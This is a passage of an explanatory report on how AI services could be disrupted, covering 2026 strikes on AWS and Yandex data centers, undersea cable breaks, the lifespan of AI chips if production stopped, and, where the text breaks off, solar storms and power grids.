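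If ADCB did depend on the damaged site, it must have found another way to run its service, because AWS was still far from repairing the buildings two days after the strikes.

### Why the data centers became targets

Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran hit the Bahrain facility deliberately, to learn what part such centers play in the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including some intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude model. Kahn notes that nobody has said publicly whether the strikes interrupted this work.

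If the claim is true, dependence on AI (and on the cloud generally) raised the hazard as well as the vulnerability. A bank's customers would have lost service partly because an army was using the same company's computers. The vulnerability multiplier can't account for this effect, because the dependence may have helped cause the strike.

In October 2026, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The UAE is reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, a ten-square-mile AI site that would be one of the world's largest.

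### Russia, October 2026

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, as well as taxi, map, email, food delivery and payment services, and it rents computing to other companies. Ukrainian drones hit its data centers at Sasovo on October 8, in Kaluga on October 9 and near Vladimir on October 11. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports two more strikes. On October 14, drones hit a data center and AI hub belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and on October 18 they hit a St. Petersburg center that serves the social network VKontakte.

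People across Russia could not call a taxi, pay, order food, check their email or talk to Alice, Yandex's voice assistant. Banks, shops and news sites that rented space from Yandex also went down, including the supermarket chain Magnit and the fast-food chain Vkusno i Tochka. Arbitration courts, which hear business disputes, reportedly lost access to databases and canceled or postponed sessions.

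The sites hit in October held only about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The disruption was far wider than that share suggests because so many unrelated companies shared the same buildings.

### Why the drills fell short

Yandex had prepared for losing a data center by regularly switching off one of its six and moving the work to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, which cites BBC News Russian. Within four days in October, it lost two centers completely and a third was damaged.

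Suppose, for simplicity, that six centers are the same size and share the work equally, and that the company keeps each piece of data in two of them, chosen at random.

| Centers lost | Work for each survivor, compared with normal | Data with both copies out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120% | None |
| 2 | 150% | 1 part in 15 |
| 3 | 200% | 1 part in 5 |

A drill that switches off one center tests the first row. If the centers normally run at 80% of capacity (an invented figure), the remaining five can do all the work by running at 96%, so the drill succeeds. If only three centers are left, they can do only 63% of the work, and some services have to stop. To keep every service running in the last row, the company would have to leave half of its equipment idle in normal times. The drill also wouldn't reveal any unreachable data, because the second copy is always at another center.

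Yandex Cloud, which rents out computing power, switched to emergency mode after the third strike. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean it had run out of spare capacity.

Companies also plan accident drills as if accidents were unrelated, but an enemy who has hit one of a company's data centers may attack another, and can hit the first again before engineers have finished moving work away from it. Yandex had apparently not planned for this. On October 11, it changed its user agreement to list drone and missile attacks among the events for which it isn't liable.

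It also advised customers to arrange backup capacity with competitors, including VK Cloud. A week later, drones hit the data center serving VKontakte, which belongs to the same group as VK Cloud. A backup supplier in the same country may offer little protection in a war.

### How far Yandex has recovered

On October 11, the day of the third strike, Yandex was already restoring Alice, search, maps, taxis and mail, though some functions were missing, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). People who kept money in Yandex Pay still couldn't access it, and the company didn't say when they would be able to. The key services were working again by the end of October, the state broadcaster Vesti reported in *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,55% данных на «Диске»* (Karpenko, 2026).

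Stored data took longer to restore. On November 10, Yandex said it had restored 97.16% of customers' data in Yandex Cloud and could not recover the other 2.84%. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that equipment was critically damaged and some customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). By December 2, Yandex had also restored access to 99.99% of files on Yandex Disk, where ordinary people keep photos and documents, as the business newspaper Vedomosti reported in *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

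All these figures are averages from Yandex. A loss of 2.84% across all customers could mean that most lost nothing while some small firms lost everything they had.

An IT industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Most experts who spoke to the Associated Press expected repairs to take months, if not years. Meanwhile, Yandex can run its services from its remaining data centers, but it has less spare capacity if drones hit another.

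The AI hardware may be the hardest to replace. All three of Yandex's supercomputers were in the data centers that drones struck, including two at Sasovo. They use Nvidia A100 accelerators, American chips from 2020 that are no longer close to the best available, but export controls make it hard for Russia to buy more. Yandex has disclosed little about the damage, so outsiders can't tell how many of the chips still work.

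Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Russian activist group Internet Protection Society, thinks the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". The Council on Foreign Relations expects them to have very little effect on the global race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Both could be right, since the loss matters a great deal to Russian developers but hardly at all to anyone else.

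### Ukraine's data centers

Russia had struck first, attacking data centers in Ukraine from September 2026 in what it called a "mandatory digital detox". The strikes disrupted internet access and television broadcasts.

Ukraine seems to have lost less than Russia did. It had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, and the Associated Press credits this with limiting the damage. Russian rules, by contrast, require companies to keep data in the country. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that the data and infrastructure are relatively easy to take down because they are all inside Russia.

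This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose. There are no comparable counts of how many people in each country lost which services, or for how long. Ukrainian companies also probably had more practice working through outages, after more than four years of attacks on the country's power grid. The two campaigns may also have differed in size.

### Was it AI that people lost?

Most of the harm came from losing ordinary cloud services, not AI. One test for separating the two is whether a service would have kept working if it had lost only its AI. The answers below are judgments, because neither Yandex nor AWS has published a breakdown.

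| What people lost | Mainly AI or ordinary cloud? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice and AI chatbots | AI | The model's answers are the service |
| Training of new Russian models | AI | It needs the accelerators |
| Taxis, deliveries and maps | Mostly ordinary cloud | Machine learning helps match drivers and choose routes, but the apps also lost accounts, orders and location data |
| Payments and banking | Ordinary cloud | A bank can't approve a transfer without its records |
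| Court sessions | Ordinary cloud | Courts lost their databases |
| Customers' stored data | Ordinary cloud | The machines holding it were damaged |

Taxis are the least certain case. Losing AI alone would probably have made waits for Yandex's taxis longer without stopping the service, because a simpler dispatch system could send the nearest free car without machine learning.

Losing AI also did less harm than losing other services. People can check the weather without Alice, but they may not be able to buy dinner if they can't reach the money in a phone app. This fits the earlier finding that most essential services depend only weakly on AI in 2026, though that may change. Some of Yandex's sites housed both ordinary servers and AI supercomputers, so a similar strike in a few years would take down the same services, plus whatever work people had handed to AI by then.

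AI services could also be the last to recover. A company short of ordinary servers can rent them from a competitor or buy whatever kind is available. Large AI models need accelerators, which are scarcer, and a country under export controls may be unable to replace them at all. After the first month of such an outage, the loss of AI might cause most of the remaining harm, even if it caused little on the first day.

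### What happens when a cable breaks

Copies in another country are useful only while users can reach them. For most of the world, that requires undersea cables, which carry nearly all data between continents. Each cable is a bundle of glass fibers about as thick as a garden hose.

The route that internet traffic takes between two places can change. Networks exchange updates with their neighbors about which destinations they can reach. When a cable breaks, the networks that used it withdraw those routes, and routers send traffic another way, usually within seconds or minutes. The new path may be longer, which adds delay. Light travels about 200,000 kilometers a second in glass, so a 10,000-kilometer detour adds 50 milliseconds in each direction. Someone already waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice the extra tenth of a second for the round trip.

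Congestion does more harm than distance. Imagine a country with four equal cables, each half full. If one breaks, the other three run at 67%, and users see little change. If two break, the remaining two are full and everything slows at busy times. If three break, the last cable can carry only half the traffic. Because the first break has almost no effect and the fourth disconnects the country, the number of cable faults is a poor measure of harm unless it is reported with the number of cables still working.

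### The Red Sea, the Baltic and Matsu

On September 6, 2025, several cables broke in the Red Sea near Jeddah, probably because a commercial ship dragged its anchor. Internet access slowed in India, Pakistan and the UAE. Microsoft's Azure cloud kept running, but the company warned customers that traffic passing through the Middle East might take longer, and it rerouted what it could. Pakistani officials expected the repairs to take four to five weeks.

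Undersea cables have few good alternatives to the Red Sea. Kahn reports that seventeen cables pass through it, carrying most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March 2026, Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz and the Houthis were again threatening the Red Sea, so both routes were in conflict zones at the same time. Doug Madory, who analyzes internet traffic at the company Kentik, said that closing both at once would be "a globally disruptive event" and that he knew of no precedent.

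Cables in the Baltic lie in shallow, busy water, with repair ships not far away. In November 2024, two data cables broke there within about a day of each other, one linking Lithuania with Sweden and the other linking Finland with Germany. The Lithuania-Sweden cable had carried about a third of Lithuania's internet capacity, according to its operator, but traffic moved to other routes and few users noticed. Crews repaired both cables after 10 or 11 days. A cable between Latvia and Sweden that broke in January 2025 took about a month to repair.

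Other links on the same seabed took much longer to repair. In October 2023, an anchor damaged the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, along with nearby data cables, and the pipeline was out of service until April 2024. Estlink 2, a power cable between the same two countries, broke on December 25, 2024, and was out for almost six months. A data center in the region could therefore lose a power link for longer than a data link, though the local grid may have other supplies.

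Investigators traced most of these breaks to passing ships. It is still disputed whether any crew acted on purpose, but a deliberate break takes about as long to repair as an accidental one.

Taiwan's Matsu islands, home to about 14,000 people, had much less backup. Two cables connected them to Taiwan's main island, and both broke within a week in February 2023. Taiwanese officials blamed a Chinese fishing boat for one break and a Chinese freighter for the other, but did not show that either ship did so deliberately. A microwave radio link kept the islands from losing contact completely, but residents described waiting ten minutes or more for a text message to go through. Full service returned at the end of March, about seven weeks after the second break.

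The volcanic eruption of January 2022 severed Tonga's only international cable, and the country waited about five weeks for a repair.

### Why repairs take weeks

The repair itself takes only days. Engineers on land find the break by sending pulses of light down the fiber and timing the reflection. A ship then sails to the spot, lifts each end of the cable in turn, splices in a new length and lowers the cable back to the seabed. Most of the delay comes before the ship arrives, because it may be busy elsewhere, loading spare cable or waiting for a permit to work in a country's waters. After three Red Sea cables broke in February 2024, crews took around five months to repair the first, partly because the break was in waters off Yemen, a country at war.

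The world has only about 60 cable ships, and many spend much of their time laying new cable. They are enough to handle repairs in ordinary years. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry group, counts about 150 to 200 faults a year around the globe, mostly caused by fishing and anchors.

A war could break many cables in one region at once. As an invented example, suppose three repair ships serve a region and each needs two weeks per repair, including travel. Three broken cables would all be working again in two weeks, but if 30 broke, the last would be out for 20 weeks. Ships might come from other regions to help, but none is likely to work during the fighting, so repairs might not begin until it stopped.

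### Which AI services need an overseas link

An AI service needs an undersea cable if its model runs in another country and no land route connects that country to the user. This is common, since most countries have no public cloud region with AI accelerators. A doctor on a Pacific island who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction is probably sending the question to another country.

Software running in a nearby data center may still need an overseas link, because it may check passwords or licenses somewhere else. Some AWS customers had this problem in October 2025. A hospital can test for it before an emergency by disconnecting the overseas link for an hour and seeing what stops working.

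Local models don't need the link, unless the equipment has to call its manufacturer to start up.

Whether a service can run on a low-capacity backup connection depends on how much data it sends. Matsu's radio link could carry about 2.2 gigabits a second at first, or roughly 160 kilobits for each resident if shared equally. At that rate, a 1,000-word answer from a language model, which is about 6 kilobytes of text, would arrive in a third of a second. A 100-megabyte medical scan sent abroad for an AI to read would take almost an hour and a half.

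In practice, a text message could take ten minutes, so the link wasn't shared that evenly. Video, software updates and photo backups fill a connection unless the operator limits them. With such limits, a clinic could probably keep using a text-based AI adviser during a cable cut that stopped remote image reading altogether.

### How long the damage lasts

| Event | First relief | Full repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
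| AWS software fault, October 2025 | Under 3 hours | About 14 and a half hours for the main services |
| Baltic data cables, November 2024 | Other routes, almost at once | 10 or 11 days |
| Matsu cables, February 2023 | Thin radio link, almost at once | About 7 weeks |
| Yandex data centers, October 2026 | Some services within days, key ones within about 3 weeks | Up to 6 months for equipment, by one estimate |
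| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | As soon as a customer could move to another region | Unfinished after 6 months, with some data lost permanently |

Repairing a damaged data center takes longer than fixing a software fault, which lasts hours because engineers can send a correction to every machine at once. Repairs require making, shipping and installing steel, transformers, cooling equipment and servers, and in a war new strikes can undo the work.

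For most users, the first column of times matters more than the second. AWS customers with copies elsewhere were back online long before the damaged buildings were repaired. But they needed undamaged data centers with room for them. After three strikes, Yandex had nearly run out of spare capacity, though its customers could still turn to other Russian providers. If a war hit several large providers at once, people would have to do without the services until repairs were finished.

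Few fallbacks are built to last six months, which is about seven times the average time hospitals work on paper after a ransomware attack.

The longer an outage lasts, the more it matters whether staff are veterans or newcomers. In the invented ten-person department from the discussion of skills, output without AI climbs in a month from 60% to 100% if all ten are veterans, and from 10% to 20% if all are newcomers. In a one-day outage, the veterans lose 0.4 service-days and the newcomers lose 0.9, about twice as much. If the outage lasts 180 days, with output rising steadily through the first month and then staying level, the veterans lose 0.2 × 30 = 6 service-days and the newcomers lose 0.85 × 30 + 0.8 × 150 = 145.5, about 24 times as much.

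Real newcomers would keep improving after the first month, so the gap would probably be smaller than that. It would still be large, and nearly all recorded outages so far have been too short to give much warning of it.

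## How long would AI last if advanced chip production stopped?

If factories stopped making advanced chips, the world's stock of AI chips would stop growing within months, but most of those already in data centers would probably still work five years later. Shortages would start much sooner, because demand for AI is rising fast and data centers have little spare capacity.

### How companies make an accelerator

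Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips. A factory then builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon, and cuts the wafer into chips. Lithography machines use light to print the pattern of each layer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that can print the finest patterns. TSMC in Taiwan has the most advanced factories, and its only close competitors are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

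An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that supplies data very quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make it, as does Micron in the United States. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. If any of these steps stops, so does the supply of finished accelerators.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that all the main AI accelerator families are moving to a single TSMC process, N3, in 2026. It forecasts that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, and that the factories will run above their rated capacity. The usual figure for Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips, about 90%, is for 2019. Its share of AI accelerators is probably still close to that, because TSMC makes most of its N3 chips in Taiwan.

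Factories elsewhere could therefore supply perhaps a tenth of normal output at first. TSMC already makes some AI chips in Arizona and has promised to invest $265 billion in the United States, enough for 12 factories (Chen, 2026, *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*). President Trump expects the country to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, questions whether production will move there fast enough, partly because labor and water are scarce. Samsung has won some orders from Tesla and Nvidia, but adapting an existing design to another company's factory probably takes more than a year.

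Packaging could delay production too. Chiam and colleagues name ASE, SPIL, Amkor and Intel as alternatives to TSMC's packaging, but ASE and SPIL are also Taiwanese. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan.

### Two ways production could stop

In the first scenario, a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan alone. South Korea still makes memory, and factories in Arizona and elsewhere still make some processors, though TSMC's American plants might struggle without engineers and suppliers in Taiwan.

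In the second scenario, all leading-edge production stops. A wider war in East Asia could cause this by also closing South Korea's factories and cutting off the parts and materials that American factories need. Older factories elsewhere could still make simpler chips, such as those that control fans and power supplies.

A milder shortage would leave more room to adjust. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. But phone makers get those wafers from TSMC too, so losing Taiwan's factories would also eliminate this reserve.

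### Why operators retire working chips

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks and nobody can repair it. Its economic life ends when the owner would do better to replace it, which often happens first. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as the older A100 but does five times as much work. A company with a fixed supply of electricity could do 2.5 times as much work by replacing its A100s with B100s.

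If nobody could buy a B100, this reason to retire the A100 would disappear. The owner would keep it as long as its work was worth more than its electricity and upkeep cost, which would nearly always be the case in a severe shortage. In March 2026, rental prices were already rising for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old. Forecasts of how long AI hardware would last without new supply should therefore be based on how long the chips physically last.

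### A model of the decline

The simplest model assumes that the stock loses the same proportion of its computing power every year:

S(t) = S₀e^(−δt)

Here S₀ is the computing power in service when production stops, t is the number of years since then, and δ is the yearly rate of permanent loss. The stock halves in ln 2 ÷ δ years. If δ is 0.09, or about 9% a year, it halves in 7.7 years, and 64% remains after five years. If δ is 0.3, it halves in 2.3 years, and 22% remains after five.

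Both rates have appeared in discussions of AI hardware, but neither comes from a count of modern accelerators that wore out for good.

### Where the 9% comes from

The lower rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the interruptions over 54 days of training, including 148 from faults in GPUs and 72 from faults in their memory. This is equivalent to (220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09 faults per GPU per year. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) relayed this calculation and added that it implies a loss of about 27% of GPUs in three years.

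But a job can be interrupted without a chip dying. Only three of Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in those 54 days required significant manual work. One bad machine can also interrupt a job many times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) traces 37 interruptions of a later Meta job to seven servers.

That later job, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 678 interruptions, 205 of them caused by faulty GPU computing or GPU memory. It averaged 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, the same calculation as for Llama 3 gives a GPU fault rate of about 3% a year. Including all faults in devices on the servers' internal connections, some of which were GPUs, raises this to 5%. Meta attributes the improvement partly to removing misbehaving GPUs faster. If the supply of new chips stopped, each GPU removed this way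 would be lost permanently unless someone could repair it.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of errors on Delta, a cluster of 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois. The average server was available 99.5% of the time, but one error put a server out of use for 23 hours. Cui and colleagues estimate that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cover such outages. Without new chips, operators would have to take those spares from their existing stock. Delta's error counts can't serve as a value for δ, because staff cleared many of the errors by resetting the GPU or restarting the server.

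### Where the 30% comes from

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, assumes that computing hardware depreciates by about 30% a year. It cites *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) for this figure, but explains that the rate covers both physical wear and obsolescence. Including obsolescence may suit a model of an economy in which chips keep improving, but it makes the rate the wrong measure for an economy with no new chips.

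The Titan supercomputer ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. Ostrouchov and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of its use (one GPU-year is one GPU installed for a year). Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) later used the same records and counted 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016 (*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*). Only a few of the newer GPUs failed. Together, these figures give an average failure rate of about 4% a year.

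This average is probably too low, because Titan's operators removed many cards before they could fail. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, choosing the ones most likely to fail. Counting all 9,500 as losses on top of the 4,220 failures still gives a rate below 14% a year. At the worst point, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, a yearly rate of 23%.

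Goedecke reads Titan's survival curves more optimistically. In the coolest of the three positions in each cabinet, over 95% of GPUs lasted three years. After six years, survival ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on the GPU's exact location. These were the best-cooled GPUs, so survival across the whole machine was lower.

Goedecke also collects reports of chips lasting a long time. Google has said that some of its TPUs, the accelerators it designs, were still running at full utilization after eight years. In February 2026, the head of AWS said the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. These reports show that chips can last this long, but not how often they do, since they don't include the chips that broke. AWS might also have had spare A100s to replace broken ones. The opposite claim, that GPUs last three years at most, has even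 weaker support, because it comes from one anonymous Google employee quoted by an anonymous investor.

### Why failures could come in waves

For more than two years, Titan's GPUs failed less often than its operators had expected. Failures began to rise in the second half of 2015 and sped up through 2016. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a summary of the 2020 study, attributes the failures to corrosion in a resistor, a small, cheap part on the circuit board. The GPU chips were fine, but staff could not easily repair the cards.

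By then, Nvidia had stopped making that model, so for a time Titan was in much the same position as the whole world would be if advanced chip production stopped. The laboratory eventually got 9,500 replacements, some from existing stocks and some newly made. Without any new production, it would have had only the existing stocks to use.

Blue Waters, a supercomputer in Illinois, used the same GPU model as Titan, mostly from the same manufacturing batch. Its operators replaced only 123 of more than 4,200 GPUs, or about 3%, over eight years, according to *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability* by Bode, King and colleagues. Differences in cooling, use or air quality might explain why Titan did so much worse. Whatever the cause, a forecast of how long one site's GPUs will last could be badly wrong if it is based on another site's record.

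Because the stock of chips is growing fast, most of the computing power in service when production stopped would be in chips only a year or two old. These chips might run well for several more years and then start failing at about the same time, especially if many shared a design with the same hidden defect. The model's smooth curve does not account for this kind of common-mode failure.

### What might remain after five years

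The table applies the model to four rates. In the scenario where only Taiwan is lost, the remaining factories add computing power equal to 10% of the original stock each year. This figure is invented, but it would be about right if the stock had been doubling every year and the remaining factories could supply a tenth of normal output.

| Yearly loss (δ) | Basis for the rate | Left after 5 years, all production stopped | Left after 5 years, Taiwan alone lost |
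| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | Titan's average | 82% | 127% |
| 0.09 | Llama 3 interruptions | 64% | 104% |
| 0.20 | Titan's older GPUs after the replacements | 37% | 68% |
| 0.30 | GATE, including obsolescence | 22% | 48% |

The 0.20 comes from a simplified example by Zimmer and colleagues. In it, Titan's 9,188 remaining older GPUs lose five nodes a day, while the 9,500 replacements lose one a day, or about 4% a year.

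For the first five years, a rate between 0.04 and 0.09 seems most likely, though it could plausibly reach about 0.20 if a widespread defect appears. Nobody has yet observed large numbers of today's accelerators for that long, and they use much more power than Titan's did. At the likely rates, even a small surviving supply of new chips makes a large difference. If only Taiwan's production were lost, the stock could hold steady or grow slowly, though it would normally have grown far more.

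The model also assumes that S₀ survives intact. A war that stopped chip production might destroy data centers too. Losing a fifth of the world's accelerators would reduce the stock by about as much as two and a half years of wear at 9% a year, and the loss would be permanent because owners could not order replacements.

### Making the stock last longer

Operators could salvage working accelerators from damaged servers. Suppose 10% of accelerators have failed, spread at random among servers that hold eight each. Only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the servers would still have all eight working, and a job that needs complete servers could not use the rest. Moving working accelerators from some damaged servers into others could bring usable capacity back to almost 90% of the original. This is harder when several chips are permanently fixed to one board.

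Running chips cooler should also make them last longer. *SSH-Net* (2026), another analysis of the Titan records, finds that GPUs at the top of each cabinet, farthest from the cold air, were less likely to survive than those at the bottom. In an invented example, running every chip 10% slower to keep it cooler reduces the yearly loss from 9% to 6%. The slowed chips do less work at first and overtake the faster ones only after three and a half years, so operators would have to decide early that the shortage was going to be long.

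More efficient software could matter more than either. GATE cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance has halved every 9 to 16 months, and software gains apply to old chips as well as new ones. The remaining chips can do as much work as before if the computing needed for each task falls at least as fast as the stock of chips. If the stock shrank by 9% a year, software efficiency would have to double only every 7.7 years to keep up, and even at 30%, only every 2.3 years. Progress would probably slow after chip production stopped, because researchers would have less computing for experiments, but it could slow a great deal and still make up for the loss of chips.

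### Other equipment that could fail first

Accelerators also need working equipment around them. Blue Waters replaced about ten disk drives a month, or more than 900 over eight years, compared with 123 GPUs. Cabinet fans failed ten times, and each failure shut down the whole cabinet almost at once. The operators had an unusual source of spares, because the manufacturer no longer stocked parts and had left them several complete racks that other customers had retired.

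After a supply stop, fans, valves and power supplies should be easier to get than accelerators, because older factories make them. But Chiam and colleagues note that the newest network switches and server processors also use TSMC's N3 process, and accelerators in a data center are of little use if they can't exchange data. Accelerator memory is another weak point. It had become the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, although on Delta it was far more reliable than the rest of the GPU.

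Wear would also affect training before inference. Most large training jobs stop completely when one GPU fails. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of the time for useful work. If age doubled the failure rate, the next failure would usually happen before the job had restarted. Their method, which keeps most of the GPUs working while a few recover, cuts the delay to 3 minutes. Developers could also limit interruptions by training on fewer GPUs.

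Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training one. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that recovers in about 10 seconds when one chip fails. The large models it runs are partly made up of many specialized components, and losing one in 32 of these barely reduced accuracy. The system handles only isolated failures, but most failures from slow wear would be isolated.

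### Who would lose access first

Rationing would begin well before most chips wore out. Suppose demand for AI doubles every year (an invented figure) while the stock of working chips shrinks by 9% a year. After two years, about 84% of the original chips would still work, but they could meet only about 21% of demand.

Customers without long contracts, such as small companies and university researchers who rent computing by the hour, would probably lose access first. The market was already tight in March 2026, when Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist GPU cloud company they knew for a small cluster and none had one available. Free chatbot users would also be at risk, because providers could earn more by using the same chips to serve paying customers.

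Countries that rent their accelerators from abroad would lose access next, because a foreign government facing a shortage at home might stop companies from serving them. China might be less exposed to the loss of Taiwan than other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations sees signs that China already expects to build its AI industry without Taiwanese factories, and Chinese regulators are considering a ban on having advanced chips made abroad.

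The companies that own the accelerators would keep access to AI longest, along with armed forces and other customers that governments chose to protect. AI laboratories could keep existing services running by moving chips from training to inference.

If chips went to the highest bidder, a hospital could lose its image-reading software while an advertising firm kept its chatbot. Keeping the hospital's software running would probably take very little of the total chip stock, since many medical models fit on a single GPU. Titan's operators rationed by reliability instead. They assigned their most reliable GPUs first to the largest jobs, where a failure did the most harm, and left smaller jobs to the older cards. Data centers could similarly give hospitals and power grids the newest and best-cooled chips, and use the chips most likely to fail for work that can safely stop and restart.

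## Would a solar storm or a high-altitude nuclear explosion disable AI?

A severe solar storm would probably leave nearly all AI chips intact but could cut off the electricity they run on. The blackout might cover a wide area for hours, and a few places might wait months for new transformers. A high-altitude nuclear explosion could cause a similar blackout and also damage the computers.

### From the Sun to a transformer

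The solar storms that threaten power grids begin with a coronal mass ejection, a huge cloud of charged gas and magnetic field that the Sun throws out. If the cloud hits Earth, it makes Earth's magnetic field fluctuate, which creates an electric field in the ground. During a strong storm, this electric field can reach several volts per kilometer, with much higher peaks in some places.

The strength of the electric fields that a solar storm induces in the ground depends partly on geology. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hard rock of the Appalachians conducts electricity poorly, so the fields there are stronger than in the sediment near the coast. In a survey of the northeastern United States, the sites with the strongest and weakest fields expected once in 100 years were both in Virginia.

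The transformers at either end of a long high-voltage power line are usually connected to the ground, so the line, the transformers and the earth form a loop. During a storm, this field drives a current around the loop, called a geomagnetically induced current. Ordinary grid current goes back and forth 50 or 60 times a second, but this current takes at least several seconds, and sometimes hours, to reverse direction, so it affects a transformer almost as a direct current would.

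Suppose a field of 5 volts per kilometer runs along a 200-kilometer line, and the whole loop has a resistance of 4 ohms (an invented figure):

voltage = 5 × 200 = 1,000 volts

current = 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 amps

The line has three sets of wires, or phases, so each carries about 83 amps of storm current. This is realistic, because the same line would carry 50 amps at 1 volt per kilometer, and *Modelling of Geomagnetically Induced Currents in the Czech Transmission Grid* (Švanda, Smičková and Výbošťoková, 2021) reports a calculated maximum of 40 amps for the Czech grid at that field strength. Real grids are more complicated, because a line at right angles to the field picks up almost no current, and current can pass from one line to the next without going through a transformer to the ground.

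### Why a small direct current can black out a grid

A transformer has an iron core whose magnetism reverses with the alternating current. A direct current pushes the magnetism to one side, so for part of every cycle the iron cannot be magnetized any further. Engineers call this half-cycle saturation.

The extra magnetism leaks out of the core and heats the windings and the metal around them, which ages the insulation and can burn it. The transformer also draws current in sharp spikes instead of a smooth wave. Protective devices can react to this distortion as if it were a fault and disconnect working equipment.

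Falling voltage is usually the most urgent problem. Saturated transformers draw much more reactive power, the part of the electricity that sustains magnetic fields without doing useful work. If the grid can't supply enough of it nearby, the voltage sags. *Relaxation Based Modeling of GMD Induced Cascading Failures in PowerModelsGMD.jl* (2021) describes how a collapse can follow when one voltage-regulating device fails and the voltage then drops rapidly as others go offline.

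The power grid in the Canadian province of Quebec collapsed this way in March 1989. It failed in about 90 seconds, and more than six million people had no power for about nine hours. Direct damage to equipment came to only about $6.5 million, according to *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024). The systems that shut the grid down were meant to protect the transformers, and they seem to have mostly succeeded.

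### How often a Carrington-size storm occurs

In September 1859, a much larger storm, known as the Carrington Event, disrupted telegraphs around the world. Operators reported sparks, fires and electric shocks, according to USGS's *What a solar superstorm could mean* (2025).

Researchers compare storms by how far they weaken the magnetic field near the equator, in nanoteslas. The 1989 storm reached −589. In *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (2026), a report from a British expert group, Hapgood, Horne and Angling favor estimates of −850 to −1,050 for the 1859 storm, or 1.4 to 1.8 times the 1989 figure.

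The storm of May 2024 was the largest since 1989. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) cites an analysis that ranks it as a 1-in-12.5-year event by magnitude and a 1-in-41-year event by duration. The storm did little harm to power grids. According to NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, some transformers set off temperature alarms, a nuclear unit in the northeastern United States reduced its output to protect a transformer, and a few devices disconnected automatically.

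The review *Extreme solar events* (2022) collects estimates of how often a storm like the one in 1859 occurs, which range from once in 49 years to once in 333 years, with a median of once in 93 years. If storms strike independently, the median implies a chance of 1 − e^(−10/93) ≈ 10% in any decade. Hapgood and colleagues give a range of 3% to 12%. In 2012, a cloud that might have caused a storm of this size crossed Earth's orbit and missed the planet by about a week.

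### How many people would lose power

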